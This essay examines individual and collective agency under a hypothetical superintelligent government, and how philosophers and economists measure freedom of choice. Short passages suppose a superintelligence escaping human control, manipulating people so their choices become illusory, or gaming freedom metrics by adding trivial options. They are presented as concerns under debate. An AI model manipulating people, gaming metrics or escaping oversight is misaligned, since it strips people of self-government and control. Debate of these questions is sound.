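# Individual choice and human agency under superintelligent government

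## What would a superintelligent government be, and what would "more choices" mean under it?

Superintelligence means an AI system, or a set of them, far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. A superintelligent governance regime is a social order in which such systems make, administer or enforce the basic rules about who owns what, what counts as a crime, and how a society raises and spends its money. No society has lived under one. Proponents expect superintelligence to help cure diseases and end scarcity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (November 2026). A government with those powers could give each person many more choices about what to do and be than any human government has. Whether people would still decide anything together is a separate question.

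For a long time, mainly philosophers and a small circle of AI researchers discussed this. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, rejected a "handover of society" to AI in a post covered by TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather not build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) found that many people around her in San Francisco counted rule by a benevolent AI among the better outcomes. Critics call the plan to let AIs take charge "handoverism". In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued that most AI companies dislike the idea but have nothing better to propose.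 Some people reject the premise. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, sees "no risk superintelligence is coming" and thinks the danger lies in the people who control the technology.

### Adviser, administrator, sovereign

Superintelligent governments differ most in who makes the final decisions. A superintelligent adviser leaves existing institutions in place. It drafts bills, forecasts the effects of taxes and finds conflicts between laws, and then a parliament, a court or an electorate decides.

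An administrator governs day to day. It collects taxes, hears cases, and allots land and licences. Humans wrote the rules it works under and can rewrite them or replace the system.

A sovereign makes the basic rules, and no person, party or majority can overrule it. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can fend off every threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a machine sovereign, which no human vote could bind. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent singleton that people would hardly notice because it enforced only a few background conditions, such as security. Someone could live a long and varied life under it and encounter its authority only if they tried to change one of those conditions.

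An adviser could become a sovereign without any change in the law if its advice were so much better than anyone else's that no minister could check it or dared refuse it. Altman and Brockman similarly suspect that even a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues exactly the aims people meant it to have, may escape control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?*, an online forum post, presents an extreme version of the worry, in which a superintelligence could predict and manipulate people so well that any choice left to them would be illusory. Several commenters disagreed, and one pointed out that a system might be able to manipulate people without being motivated to, if its makers had given it the goal of leaving humans in charge. These arguments all rest on imagined cases, since nobody has a superintelligent adviser to observe. They do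 suggest that a practical way to tell which regime a society has is to ask what its people could still stop or undo, whatever the constitution says.

### Options, agency and control

"More choices" covers several things that can increase or decrease independently. An option is something a person could do or bring about if they chose to. Someone who lives a thousand miles from a medical school and cannot pay the fare does not have the option of studying medicine, even if the law lets anyone do so. A person's opportunity set is all the options open to them at one time.

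Individual agency is a person's capacity to form aims and bring about outcomes by acting on them. Having many options does not guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes a driver who turns left at a fork and right at a crossroads. Every road is open to her, but she is driving to the tobacco shop because she craves cigarettes, and the trip will probably make her miss a train to an appointment she cares about. She is failing to act on the aim that she herself thinks more important.

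Aggregate agency is a total or weighted summary of many people's individual agency, much as national income summarizes what many people earn. Collective agency is the capacity of people acting together to decide and change the direction of their society. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. That decision requires collective agency, because no individual can make it alone, however many options they have, and a billion people's private options do not add up to the capacity to make it together.

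Control is the power to determine an outcome, including the power to stop or reverse it. A person may have agency without control. One commenter on the forum post imagined a machine that cares, very slightly, whether a man sips his water at 10:04:22 or three seconds later, and that arranges everything he sees and hears so that he sips at the moment it prefers. The commenter thought that if the machine did the same with every other event, humans would have lost all control, though not necessarily their agency. The man still wants the water and reaches for it, but the desire may not be his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Christman holds that a person is unfree when manipulation has produced the desire on which they act.

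### Berlin's two questions

A superintelligent government would enlarge what Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) calls negative liberty, but it might take away what the essay calls positive liberty. Negative liberty is the area in which a person or group can act without interference from other people. Positive liberty concerns who or what determines what someone does, and it means being one's own master or, for a people, governing itself.

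A government can give people wide personal freedom but no part in ruling, as Berlin's "liberal-minded despot" does. Berlin granted that self-government may on the whole protect civil liberties better than other systems do, but he found no necessary connection between them. A benevolent machine sovereign would be that despot with far greater means. The statements of 2026 tend not to separate personal freedom from self-government. OpenAI lists individual agency, freedom and humanity's control over its future as things to preserve, without asking whether they could conflict, and Wang offers greater agency for all humans as the alternative to a handover. The difficult case, which Berlin's analysis allows, is a handover that gives individuals more agency.

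Berlin's account of liberty needs some adjustment before it fits machines. He counted only interference by other human beings as a loss of liberty, so a man who cannot read because he is blind is unable to read but not unfree. Much of what a superintelligent regime could add would be ability, such as a cure, a skill or the means to travel. By Berlin's rule, much of that would give people more options without increasing their liberty. Other theorists of negative liberty argue that a lack of means can also make people less free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their example of someone too poor to buy a jacket: if she tries to carry it off, the shopkeeper will stop her, so her poverty exposes her to interference. Read literally, Berlin's rule would also exclude interference by a machine that locks a door on its own initiative. It makes more sense to count the regime among the "others"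 whose interference matters, whoever built it.

Berlin also feared rulers who claim to know what people want better than the people do. He wrote that overruling a man for his own good may sometimes benefit him, but that it is a trick to say he has chosen it because his "true" self would. A system that could predict everyone's considered opinions could make that claim more credibly than any human party. Its defenders could argue that society still governs itself, since its people would have voted for the same rules after enough reflection. Berlin would reply that people have not made a choice just because they would make it if they were wiser.

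### Constant's two liberties

Benjamin Constant had drawn a similar contrast in *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*, a lecture he gave at the Athénée Royal in Paris in 1819. He was more interested than Berlin in how a people might give up one kind of liberty.

The ancients understood liberty as a direct share in collective power. They debated war and peace in the public square, voted on laws and called magistrates to account, but they had almost no private independence. In Sparta, a musician could not add a string to his lyre without offending the magistrates. Modern people want to choose their own work, religion and company, and to use their property and time as they like. They also keep some influence over government, but it is occasional and diluted. Constant traced the change to three causes. Modern states are so large that one citizen's influence is imperceptible,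 commerce fills people's days, and the end of slavery in Europe took away the leisure that had let 20,000 Athenians spend their time in the assembly. Capable machines could restore that leisure, but they would not make states smaller, and they would multiply the private pursuits that compete with politics for attention.

Constant thought it useless and dangerous to demand that modern people sacrifice private independence for a share in power. But he also feared that people absorbed in their own affairs would surrender political power too easily to rulers who were glad to take it. He imagined those rulers saying, "leave this happiness to us and we shall give it to you." He rejected the offer partly because private freedoms have no guarantee without political liberty, and partly because deciding public questions develops people's minds and characters. A ruler that was certain never to turn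 on its subjects would answer the first objection, but its subjects would still lose that chance to develop.

He modeled the practical arrangement on a rich man's steward. The owner hands over the work, watches the steward closely, stays well informed about the business and keeps the right to dismiss him. This requires a lot of the owner, who has to be able to read the accounts. An administrator in a superintelligent regime is in the steward's position, but nobody has the right to dismiss a sovereign.

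Constant concluded that institutions should combine the two liberties. Berlin sounds less hopeful in a 1962 television interview, reproduced in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, where he saw "no possibility of reconciliation" between the two views of freedom. But he was talking about what "freedom" means. A country can have both a wide private sphere and a working vote even if no single idea of freedom covers them.

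### A town of 1,000 adults

An invented town of 1,000 adults illustrates the contrast numerically. Today each adult can reach 16 life plans, where a plan is a combination of work, home, company and pursuits that the person could actually carry through. Choice is measured in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes a person can bring about for sure, so 16 plans make 4 bits and each doubling adds one more. The town also holds yes-or-no votes on eight basic rules, such as whether newcomers may settle or whether land passes by inheritance, which allows 2⁸ = 256 different sets of rules.

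Then a superintelligent sovereign takes over. Each adult can now reach 1,024 plans, or 10 bits, and the town votes on nothing.

| | Today | Under the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Life plans within each adult's reach | 16 | 1,024 |
| Bits of choice per adult | 4 | 10 |
| Individual total for the town | 4,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| Basic rules open to a vote | 8 | 0 |
| Rule books the town can choose among | 256 | 1 |

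The individual total, the simplest form of aggregate agency, rises from 4,000 bits to 10,000 under the regime. Joint control falls from 8 bits to zero because only one rule book is possible. Adding the two gives 4,008 bits today and 10,000 under the regime, and the end of self-government subtracts only 0.2 per cent of today's sum. The loss is this small because the sum gives a vote on inheritance, which sets terms for all 1,000 people, the same weight as one resident's list of plans growing from 16 to 32.

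Asking the residents one at a time would not reveal the loss either. No single voter can guarantee any of the 256 rule books, so by the definition of a bit, no adult had individual control over the rules before. Each adult gains six bits and loses none, so only the town acting together has lost anything. Constant noticed the same thing about the modern citizen, who is lost in the multitude and can almost never perceive the influence he exercises.

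The example assumes that nobody's plan interferes with a neighbour's, that people are better off with 1,024 plans than with 16, and that the regime won't later take the plans away. It also assumes that the town trades its votes for the plans, though the arithmetic doesn't require this, and an administrator could provide 1,024 plans while the town keeps its eight votes. A defender of the sovereign could answer that votes endanger choices too, citing the permanent minority described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whose members take part in a democratic process and remain oppressed. In the town, 501 adults might use the eight rules to push the other 499 back to 16 plans or fewer. A sovereign could prevent that by fixing the rules permanently, but then the town could not repeal a bad one.

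## How can the amount of choice a person has be measured?

In a hypothetical town, each adult has 16 possible life plans before a superintelligent government takes over and 1,024 afterwards. If the amount of choice is the number of options, this is a large increase. The increase looks much smaller if most of the new plans differ from the old ones only in the colour of the front door. Measuring the options in bits doesn't capture this difference, because more options always give more bits.

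Economists have mostly tried to rank sets of options by how much freedom of choice they offer. Philosophers have more often tried to measure a person's overall freedom, which may also depend on what other people prevent that person from doing.

### Three axioms that lead to counting

The debate among economists centres on a theorem in Pattanaik and Xu (1990), *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. The paper proposes three axioms that a ranking of opportunity sets should satisfy if it concerns only freedom of choice, and not whether more of it makes people better off.

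- Indifference between no-choice situations: all sets with a single option offer the same freedom. A commuter who can only take the train has no choice, and neither has a commuter who can only cycle.
- Strict monotonicity: two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Independence: if the same new option joins two sets, their ranking does not change. It does not change either if both sets lose an option they share.

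Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) note in *Ranking Sets of Objects* that the tie required by the no-choice axiom makes sense if the aim is to rank only the freedom to choose, not how good the final choice is. The train and the bicycle can then tie even if the train is far better.

Together the axioms force a simple count. The proof also needs the ranking to be transitive, which means that if one set offers at least as much freedom as another, and that one at least as much as a third, then the first offers at least as much as the third. Take a commuter who might travel by train, tram, bicycle or ferry. Four steps show that {train, tram} and {bicycle, ferry} offer the same freedom:

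1. {train} ties with {bicycle}, because neither offers a choice.
2. Adding the tram to both keeps them level, so {train, tram} ties with {bicycle, tram}.
3. {tram} ties with {ferry}, because neither offers a choice. Adding the bicycle to both makes {bicycle, tram} tie with {bicycle, ferry}.
4. {train, tram} and {bicycle, ferry} both tie with {bicycle, tram}, so they tie with each other.

Swapping one option at a time in the same way shows that any two sets of equal size tie. Strict monotonicity ranks {train, tram} above {train}. Adding the bicycle to both preserves that order, so {train, tram, bicycle} ranks above {train, bicycle}. Since all sets of three tie with each other, and so do all sets of two, every set of three ranks above every set of two. Repeating this step for larger sets shows that the ranking depends only on the number of options.

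The theorem ranks sets of options by how much freedom they offer, but it doesn't measure how much more freedom one set offers than another. It doesn't imply that four options offer twice as much freedom as two, because the number of options and the logarithm of that number fit the axioms equally well as measures of freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu took the result as a warning. Each axiom sounds plausible, but together they exclude any information about what the options are, and Pattanaik and Xu called the rule "naive". Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traced the problem by weakening the axioms one at a time. If adding a second option only has to leave freedom no lower than before, just two rankings survive, the count and a ranking on which all sets tie. If independence applies only when options are added to the sets and not when they are removed, the axioms also allow counts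 with a ceiling, on which a fourth option, for example, might add nothing. None of these rankings depends on what the options are like, so Foster concluded that the no-choice axiom is mainly responsible for excluding this information. He considered counting reasonable for someone who cannot tell one option from another, but people usually know something about which options they prefer.

### The red bus and the blue bus

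Suppose a red bus and a blue bus run the same route at the same times for the same fare. One commuter can take the train or the red bus, and another can take either bus. Both have two options, but the first seems to have more choice.

The independence axiom fails here. The no-choice axiom ranks {train} equal to {blue bus}, so independence requires {train, red bus} to rank equal to {blue bus, red bus}. But adding the red bus gives more choice to a commuter who has only the train than to one who has only the blue bus, because the two buses are nearly the same. If nobody cares about colour at all, strict monotonicity fails too, because the two buses then offer no more choice than one.

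Someone could also avoid the problem by denying that {train} and {blue bus} offer the same freedom and saying instead that the two sets can't be ranked. Then there is no tie for independence to extend to the larger sets. Foster needs this response because he rejects the half of independence about removing options but regards the half about adding them as fundamental to the idea of freedom, and the bus example contradicts that half too if the two sets are tied.

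### How different the options are

An obvious repair is to measure variety. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed comparing the ranges of sets. Imagine a chart of journey time against comfort, with the train in one corner and both buses at the same point in another. The set {train, red bus} stretches across the chart, while {red bus, blue bus} covers a single point. Adding the blue bus to the first set does not extend its range. This gives the right answer for the buses. But if range depends only on the outermost options, a tram halfway between the train and the buses in journey time and comfort would add nothing, though many commuters would be glad to have it. Klemisch-Ahlert also looked for ways to settle conflicts between the range of a set and the number of options in it.

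The economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe instead measured choice by the features of the options. Each feature has a weight, and a set's score is the total weight of the features that at least one of its options has. Suppose that being a train and being a bus each have a weight of 4, and that each bus colour has a weight of 0.1. Then {train, red bus} scores 8.1, {red bus, blue bus} scores 4.2, and all three together score 8.2. The blue bus adds 0.1 to a set that already contains the red one, and the tram would add the weight of its own features.

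Someone has to choose the weights, and people may disagree about them. A person who photographs buses, for example, might give colour a weight of 4. More data would not settle such a disagreement. Côté (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, contrasts measuring freedom with measuring inflation. Economists who disagree about the inflation rate still agree that they are trying to measure how much prices have risen, while people who disagree about how to measure freedom disagree about what it is.

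### The best option, now or later

Economists usually value a set of options by the best option in it, since a person can take only one. They call this the indirect-utility measure. For a commuter who prefers the train, {train, red bus} is worth as much as {train} and more than {red bus, blue bus}. For one who prefers the bus, the red bus alone is worth as much as all three options. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer. On this measure, she has as much freedom when engineering is the only job open to her as when she can choose it from among dozens of jobs.

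A measure can combine quality and quantity, for example by comparing the best option in each set and using the number of options to break ties. But for the commuter who prefers the bus, {train, red bus} and {red bus, blue bus} tie again, because their best options are equally good and each set has two options. Foster also thinks such combinations look arbitrary unless someone can explain why options a person never takes have value.

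The economist David Kreps gave one explanation in 1979, which is that people may not yet know what they will want. Suppose that on 70 per cent of mornings a commuter values the train at 10 and any bus at 4, and that on the rest she values any bus at 10 and the train at 4. If she has to fix her options the night before, the train alone has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and the two buses together have one of 5.8. The train and the red bus together are worth 10, because she can always take the one she wants. Adding the blue bus gains her nothing unless the red bus might break down. Barberà and colleagues also allow for the possibility that an option disappears before the time comes to choose.

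The economist Kenneth Arrow assigned probabilities to the preferences a person might turn out to have. Foster points out that if every possible preference is equally likely, Arrow's method can rank sets of options the same way as simply counting the options in each. Counting therefore suits someone who has no idea what they will want.

If a superintelligent government could predict with certainty what each person would want, the flexibility measure would give no value to any option except the predicted one. The government could then remove all the others without lowering anyone's score.

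### What a reasonable person might want

To avoid this result, some economists consider the preferences a reasonable person might have, regardless of what this particular person will want. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden developed the idea in 1982, and Pattanaik and Xu adopted a version of it in 1998. On this approach, a perfect forecast of a commuter's wishes would not change how much choice she has.

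Foster's related measure, effective freedom, uses all the preferences that a person might turn out to have. One set offers at least as much effective freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under all of these preferences, and strictly more if its best option is also better under at least one. {train, red bus} offers more than {red bus, blue bus}, because someone who prefers trains does better with it and someone who prefers buses does equally well. Adding the blue bus to {train, red bus} changes nothing. {train} and {red bus} cannot be ranked, because some people prefer one and some the other, so the problem with independence does not arise.

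People have more effective freedom when their options suit very different wishes. In another of Foster's examples, Kamala sometimes wants a film with lots of dancing and few fights, and sometimes the opposite. A film full of dancing and a film full of fights give her more effective freedom than two films that each mix dancing and fights, whichever mood she is in.

The measure leaves many pairs of sets unranked, and the number grows as more preferences count as reasonable. If just one reasonable preference puts the blue bus ahead of the red bus and the red bus ahead of the train, {train, red bus} no longer ranks above {red bus, blue bus}. If every possible preference counts as reasonable, one set ranks above another only if it contains everything in the other and something more. The results therefore depend heavily on who decides which preferences are reasonable. A government could declare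 the preferences of everyone who would choose an option unreasonable, then remove the option without lowering its own score.

Puppe calls an option essential to a set if removing it would leave the person with less freedom. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, compare two sets by combining them, finding the options that are essential to the combination, and ranking higher the set that contains more of those options. If every option is essential to every set that contains it, their rule is the same as counting options. One way to decide which options are essential is to pick those that rank first under at least one reasonable preference.

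The two buses are a problem for this rule. If they are exact duplicates, the commuter loses nothing when either one is removed from {red bus, blue bus}, so neither is essential. But Puppe and Xu require every set to contain at least one essential option. They suggest using only preferences without ties. If the red bus always ranks just ahead of the blue one, the essential options among the three are the train and the red bus, and {train, red bus} beats {red bus, blue bus} by two essential options to one. However, {train, red bus} also beats {train, blue bus} by two to one, even though the color of the bus makes no difference to the commuter's freedom. If some reasonable people prefer red and others prefer blue, both buses are essential. Then {train, red bus} and {red bus, blue bus} tie at two each, as they do when all options are simply counted. Puppe and Xu acknowledge that their ranking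 does not account for how similar the options are.

This rule can also produce circular rankings. Suppose that three slow buses are essential only when the train is not available, while the train, the bicycle and the ferry are always essential. The three buses rank above the bicycle and the ferry, with three essential options to two. The bicycle and the ferry rank above the train, with two to one. But the train ranks above the three buses, with one to zero, because no bus is essential when the train is available. An official who used this rule could replace the train with a bicycle and a ferry, replace those with three slow buses, then replace the buses with the original train, and report more freedom at every step.

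### How accessible each option is

All these measures treat an option as something a person either has or lacks. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), a commentary on an earlier article by Côté, describes his argument against this view. Weak-Willed Willy and Resolute Regina have the same four options every evening: applying for jobs, solving logic problems, writing essays, or drinking with friends. Both think they ought to work. Regina does whatever she decides to do, while Willy nearly always ends up drinking.

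Côté gives each option a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that the person would succeed in choosing it if they intended to, and adds up the weights. If Regina has four options and always succeeds, she scores 4. If Willy has the same options but always succeeds only at drinking, and at each of the other three one time in five, he scores 1.6. The commentary suggests also applying the idea to money and social position, since a poor person may have to work much harder than a rich one to reach the same options.

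A plan with a 95 per cent chance of success adds 0.95 to Côté's total but nothing to the town's total in bits, which leaves out anything uncertain. Weighting options by their chance of success does not solve the problem of near-duplicates, though. If a commuter who uses a wheelchair can board the train half the time and either bus every time, {train, red bus} scores 1.5 and {red bus, blue bus} scores 2. Côté's thesis develops separate measures of how diverse the options are and how easily an option could be taken away.

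### Free and unfree actions

Hillel Steiner, a political philosopher, objected to measuring liberty by what people are able to do. He saw liberty as a relation between people. Schmidt (2013), in *Freedom and its Distribution*, quotes his argument that a member of an advanced society can do many more things than someone in a less advanced one, but that other people also restrain him from doing many more. Steiner therefore proposed a ratio:

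overall freedom = free actions ÷ (free actions + unfree actions)

An unfree action is one that other people prevent. Actions that are impossible for other reasons are left out of the ratio. Suppose each adult in the town today has 16 open plans and other people block 4 more. The ratio is 16 ÷ 20, or 80 per cent. If the new regime opens 1,024 plans but blocks another 3,072 that its technology has made possible, the ratio falls to 25 per cent, although every adult has 64 times as many open plans. People are not unfree to live for 200 years while nobody knows how to make that possible. Once the regime has the treatment and withholds it, living that long counts in the ratio as something they are unfree to do.

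One weakness of the ratio is that a person with only one possible action and no prevented ones would score 100 per cent. The ratio also requires a way to count actions, which is difficult. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who moves his arm, operates a pump, refills a water supply and poisons the people who drink from it. He could be described as doing four things or one. The total could grow without limit as actions are redescribed or divided into smaller parts. Drinking a cup of coffee, for example, consists of sips, and each sip has parts of its own.

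Ian Carter tried to solve this in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the first book-length treatment of the subject according to the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom*. He divides space and time into equal units and considers which of them a person's body, and the things the person moves, could occupy. Describing a movement in a new way does not add to the total, and because the units have a fixed size, they cannot be divided endlessly. Schmidt compares a prisoner who spends a day in an 8-cubic-metre cell with one in a 16-cubic-metre cell of the same height. Both cells contain infinitely many points, but the second prisoner has more space to move in.

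Nobody could do this calculation for a whole life. The philosopher Matthew Kramer replied that the aim is to show that overall freedom is a coherent quantity, and Schmidt adds that anyone who wants a practical approximation has to know what they are approximating. Carter leaves the options' value out of the measure. Schmidt disagrees because ten good options seem to him to offer more freedom than ten terrible ones.

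Carter's other change was to count sets of compossible actions, meaning actions that a person could do together or in sequence. Suppose someone can take one of three courses this year and one of three jobs next year. If each course leads to only one of the jobs, there are three possible sequences. If any course can lead to any job, there are nine. Counting the courses and jobs separately gives six in both cases. If only a licensing rule ties each job to a course, Steiner's ratio is 6 out of 6 (100 per cent) for separate actions, but 3 out of 9 (33 per cent) for sequences. Counting sets also accounts for threats. In a repressive society, a woman may be able to leave her house and may be able to avoid punishment, but not both.

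Kramer found that counting sets brings back the problem with the buses. Carter had argued that his measure would reward variety without a special rule, because similar options are mostly different ways of doing the same thing, whereas unlike options lead to different things. But someone with two cycle routes to the same swimming pool has two sets of compossible actions, and so does someone with one route to the pool and another to a leisure centre with a laser game, so they score the same.

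Schmidt's remedy is to divide time into segments, count the sets within each segment and add up the results. Suppose that both people go home afterwards. In the first segment, each has two possible combinations of journey and activity. In the second, the swimmer can only go home from the pool, while the other person can go home from the pool or the leisure centre. The swimmer's total is 3 and the other person's is 4, so the person with the more varied options scores higher.

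Counting by segments also avoids an odd result about whole lives. Suppose one person spends 80 years tied to a bed and then has a trillion options for the last two minutes, while another has a trillion possible sequences of action spread over a normal lifetime. A simple count of sequences gives them equal freedom. Counting by segments gives the person in bed almost no freedom for those 80 years. Schmidt admits that how long the segments should be is a practical question with no single right answer.

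### Many variants or a few unlike lives

Two versions of the town's new regime show how these measures differ. In each, an adult starts with 16 plans and is prevented from carrying out 100 others. One version offers 64 variants of each plan that differ only in details such as the colour of the front door, for a total of 1,024 plans. The other adds four plans unlike any of the 16, such as spending years exploring the deep sea, for a total of 20.

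| Measure | 64 variants of each plan | Four unlike lives |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | 1,024 | 20 |
| Bits | 10 | 4.3 |
| Variety | Hardly changes | Rises |
| Best option | Rises slightly for people who like a new variant best | Rises for people who prefer one of the new lives |
| Future flexibility | Rises slightly | Rises for people who might come to want one of the new lives |
| Reasonable preferences | Unchanged if no reasonable person would choose by such details | Rises if a reasonable person could put a new life first |
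| Accessibility | Up to 1,024 | Up to 20 |
| Steiner's ratio, one action per plan | 91 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Carter's sets of actions | Rises with every physical difference, however small | Rises, and by more if the count goes by segments |

The variants score highest on measures that weight each plan independently of the person's other plans. Because variants are also easy to produce, a government judged by the number of plans, or a machine trained to raise that number, would have little reason to offer anyone a new kind of life. The measures that favour the four unlike lives require a judgement about which differences matter, and a regime that made this judgement itself would partly determine its own score.

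## Are people better off with far more choices?

Anyone would agree that some new options are worth having, such as a cure for a deaf person who wants to hear. People disagree about whether having more choice benefits someone beyond the value of the particular options, and whether it still does when that person already has plenty of choice.

### What options are for

The simplest reason to want another option is that it may serve a present aim better than the existing ones. Having more options also helps people if their preferences change. Schmidt, for example, hated olives and coffee as a child and now likes both. He cites a psychological study in which people of all ages underestimated how much their personalities would change over the next ten years, even when they accepted that they had changed a good deal over the last ten. People who make that mistake will give up options too readily.

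Côté adds that options can have what he calls diagnostic value. They can teach people about themselves, and that knowledge makes them better at judging and choosing. Someone who is offered work abroad and finds herself hoping the visa will fall through has learned something about what she wants, even if she never goes.

Schmidt also values freedom because it gives people personal control, which he defines as the ability to change bad circumstances and the sense that they can. Its opposite, helplessness, often contributes to depression. This control depends on whether parents, employers and governments respond when someone objects, and having many options doesn't guarantee that they will. A person with 1,024 life plans to choose from could still feel helpless if her complaints never changed anything.

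### Carter's case for freedom as such

Ian Carter holds that freedom has non-specific value, meaning that a list of the goods that particular options bring would not fully describe its value. Money has this kind of value too, even though it is only a means. People want more of it before they have decided what to buy.

Côté sets out four arguments that Carter gives for this view. First, a released prisoner is overjoyed at being able to do things in general, and need not have any particular thing in mind. Second, people's ends change and they can't be sure what they will want later, so they have reason to want freedom whatever those ends turn out to be. Third, a liberal state often can't tell which options matter to whom, and its neutrality between ideas of the good life seems to forbid it from deciding. Fourth, autonomy involves taking risks, holding to principles and admitting mistakes, which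 people can do in pursuit of almost any aim, so autonomy requires freedom in general.

Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, tests the view with an example of two contented communists in the 1970s. Vasilij lives in Moscow, where communism is his only option, while Rose lives in New York and could have been many other things. Both do exactly what they want, yet many people would judge Rose's life better, and the obvious explanation is that she is freer.

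Pellegrino rejects that explanation because it leads to what he calls the liberal repugnant conclusion. If the extent of a person's freedom adds value by itself, then for any set of options that includes something worthwhile, a large enough set of worthless options will be better. Suppose that the option of becoming a doctor is worth 100, and that every option adds 1 for the freedom it brings. Someone who can only become a doctor scores 101, while someone with 102 worthless occupations to choose from scores 102. A regime that could invent as many occupations as it liked could always get the higher score by adding worthless ones.

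Carter can avoid the conclusion. In *Grounding Equal Freedom* he says that freedom's value as such and its value in terms of other goods both matter, and that its value as such need not grow at a constant rate. If that value levelled off and never exceeded 50, no number of worthless occupations would outrank medicine. More freedom would always add some value, but very little for people who already had thousands of options.

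Pellegrino himself thinks that freedom adds no value but allows other things to have value. He compares three lives. Ludwig, a gifted pianist, was put in front of a piano before he knew what an instrument was, and has never been able to imagine living differently. Franz, the son of poor peasants, came to the violin late and chose it. Wolfgang has drifted freely from one failed venture to another. Pellegrino ranks Franz first, because he achieved something worthwhile freely, then Ludwig, then Wolfgang, who was free but achieved nothing worthwhile. On this account, extra options don't benefit a person who never uses her freedom for anything of value.

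### When the ruler knows what people will want

Much of the case for freedom as such depends on ignorance, and the economist Friedrich Hayek relied on this argument even more than Carter does. In a passage reprinted in *The Essential F. A. Hayek*, he argued that people should be free mainly because nobody can know many of the things that determine whether they will achieve their aims. He conceded that there would be little case for liberty if people could know everything, including their own future desires. Econlib (2017) calls this a bad overstatement and argues that the case would remain strong even if everyone knew exactly how they would use their freedom. A government that knew what people wanted could still refuse to let them have it.

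Hayek imagined that everybody might know everything, but a superintelligent government might know what would suit each person while the person did not. Schmidt describes a benevolent dictator who decides what choices other people have without knowing their individual tastes. The dictator does know that most people prefer juice to muddy water, so he should make sure juice is available. If he also knew what each person would want each day, he could give each person one drink, and no one would be thirstier or less pleased.

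A forecast would have to be extremely good to make other options useless as insurance against its errors. Suppose that a system is right about 99.9 per cent of a person's decisions and that its errors are independent. Over 1,000 decisions it will make one mistake on average, and the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. Insurance hardly matters if the mistake is about lunch, but if it is about a marriage or a career, the person will want alternatives that stay open long enough for her to notice the mistake.

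Even a perfect forecast wouldn't always settle what to provide, because what people want depends partly on what they come across. A girl might fall in love with the cello if someone gave her one, but be quite happy without it otherwise. The system could predict both outcomes correctly and still have to choose which to bring about. A forecast also wouldn't undermine the autonomy argument. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Schmidt cites, holds that autonomous decisions require a person to reject options, and someone who, like Ludwig, receives the best life with no alternatives has rejected nothing. The neutrality argument is more vulnerable, because a state that gave each citizen whatever that citizen would come to value might not have to rank their ways of life.

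The best argument for an enormous range of choice is insurance, since any option might turn out to be the one a person needs. This argument favours adding options indefinitely, but it depends on uncertainty about what the person will need. The reasons for choice that would hold even if a superintelligence could predict this perfectly don't require a very long list. A person can reject alternatives, hold to a principle and admit a mistake with a few dozen serious possibilities. A superintelligence could therefore weaken the best argument for an enormous range of choice while making that range possible.

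### Raz's adequate range

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of good options, but not the largest possible range. He imagined a man who falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there with enough to eat. The man can decide when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but he can't decide anything important. Raz also imagined a woman on a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly. Her decisions are matters of life and death, and she has no attention left for anything else. Raz considered neither person autonomous, because an adequate range includes both important and trivial choices. He also thought the options must differ from one another, so hundreds of identical houses offer no real choice compared with a flat in town and a house in the suburbs.

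The options also have to be good. Schmidt imagines a Devil who makes hell as free as heaven by Carter's measure, the physical extent of what people can do. Someone in hell might have 3,000 terrible options, and someone in heaven 3,000 wonderful ones. Carter could accept that the two are equally free and say that heaven is better for other reasons. Raz thought autonomy was valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, so on his view the choices in hell would be worthless to the people making them.

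Raz's standard requires someone to judge which options are good and how many are enough, and Carter's point about neutrality is a reason not to let a government do it. A range that is adequate for most people may also leave out the one pursuit an unusual person would have built her life around. So even someone who accepts Raz's view of individual lives has a reason to want a society with far more variety than any one member needs.

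### When an option harms the person who has it

Gerald Dworkin, in "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (1982), argued that extra options can leave people worse off. *Dworkin on Choice*, a page of class notes from Pomona College, explains that the opposite assumption is tempting because nobody has to take an extra option, so it helps those who want it and seems not to harm anyone else.

One of Dworkin's counterexamples is prenatal testing. When there was no test for Down's syndrome, parents could not know in advance whether their child would have it. Once they can find out during pregnancy and can legally end the pregnancy, having such a child becomes more a matter of choice, according to the notes from Pomona College. Parents who would have welcomed the child may now have to justify themselves to relatives, and they are responsible for the outcome whichever way they decide.

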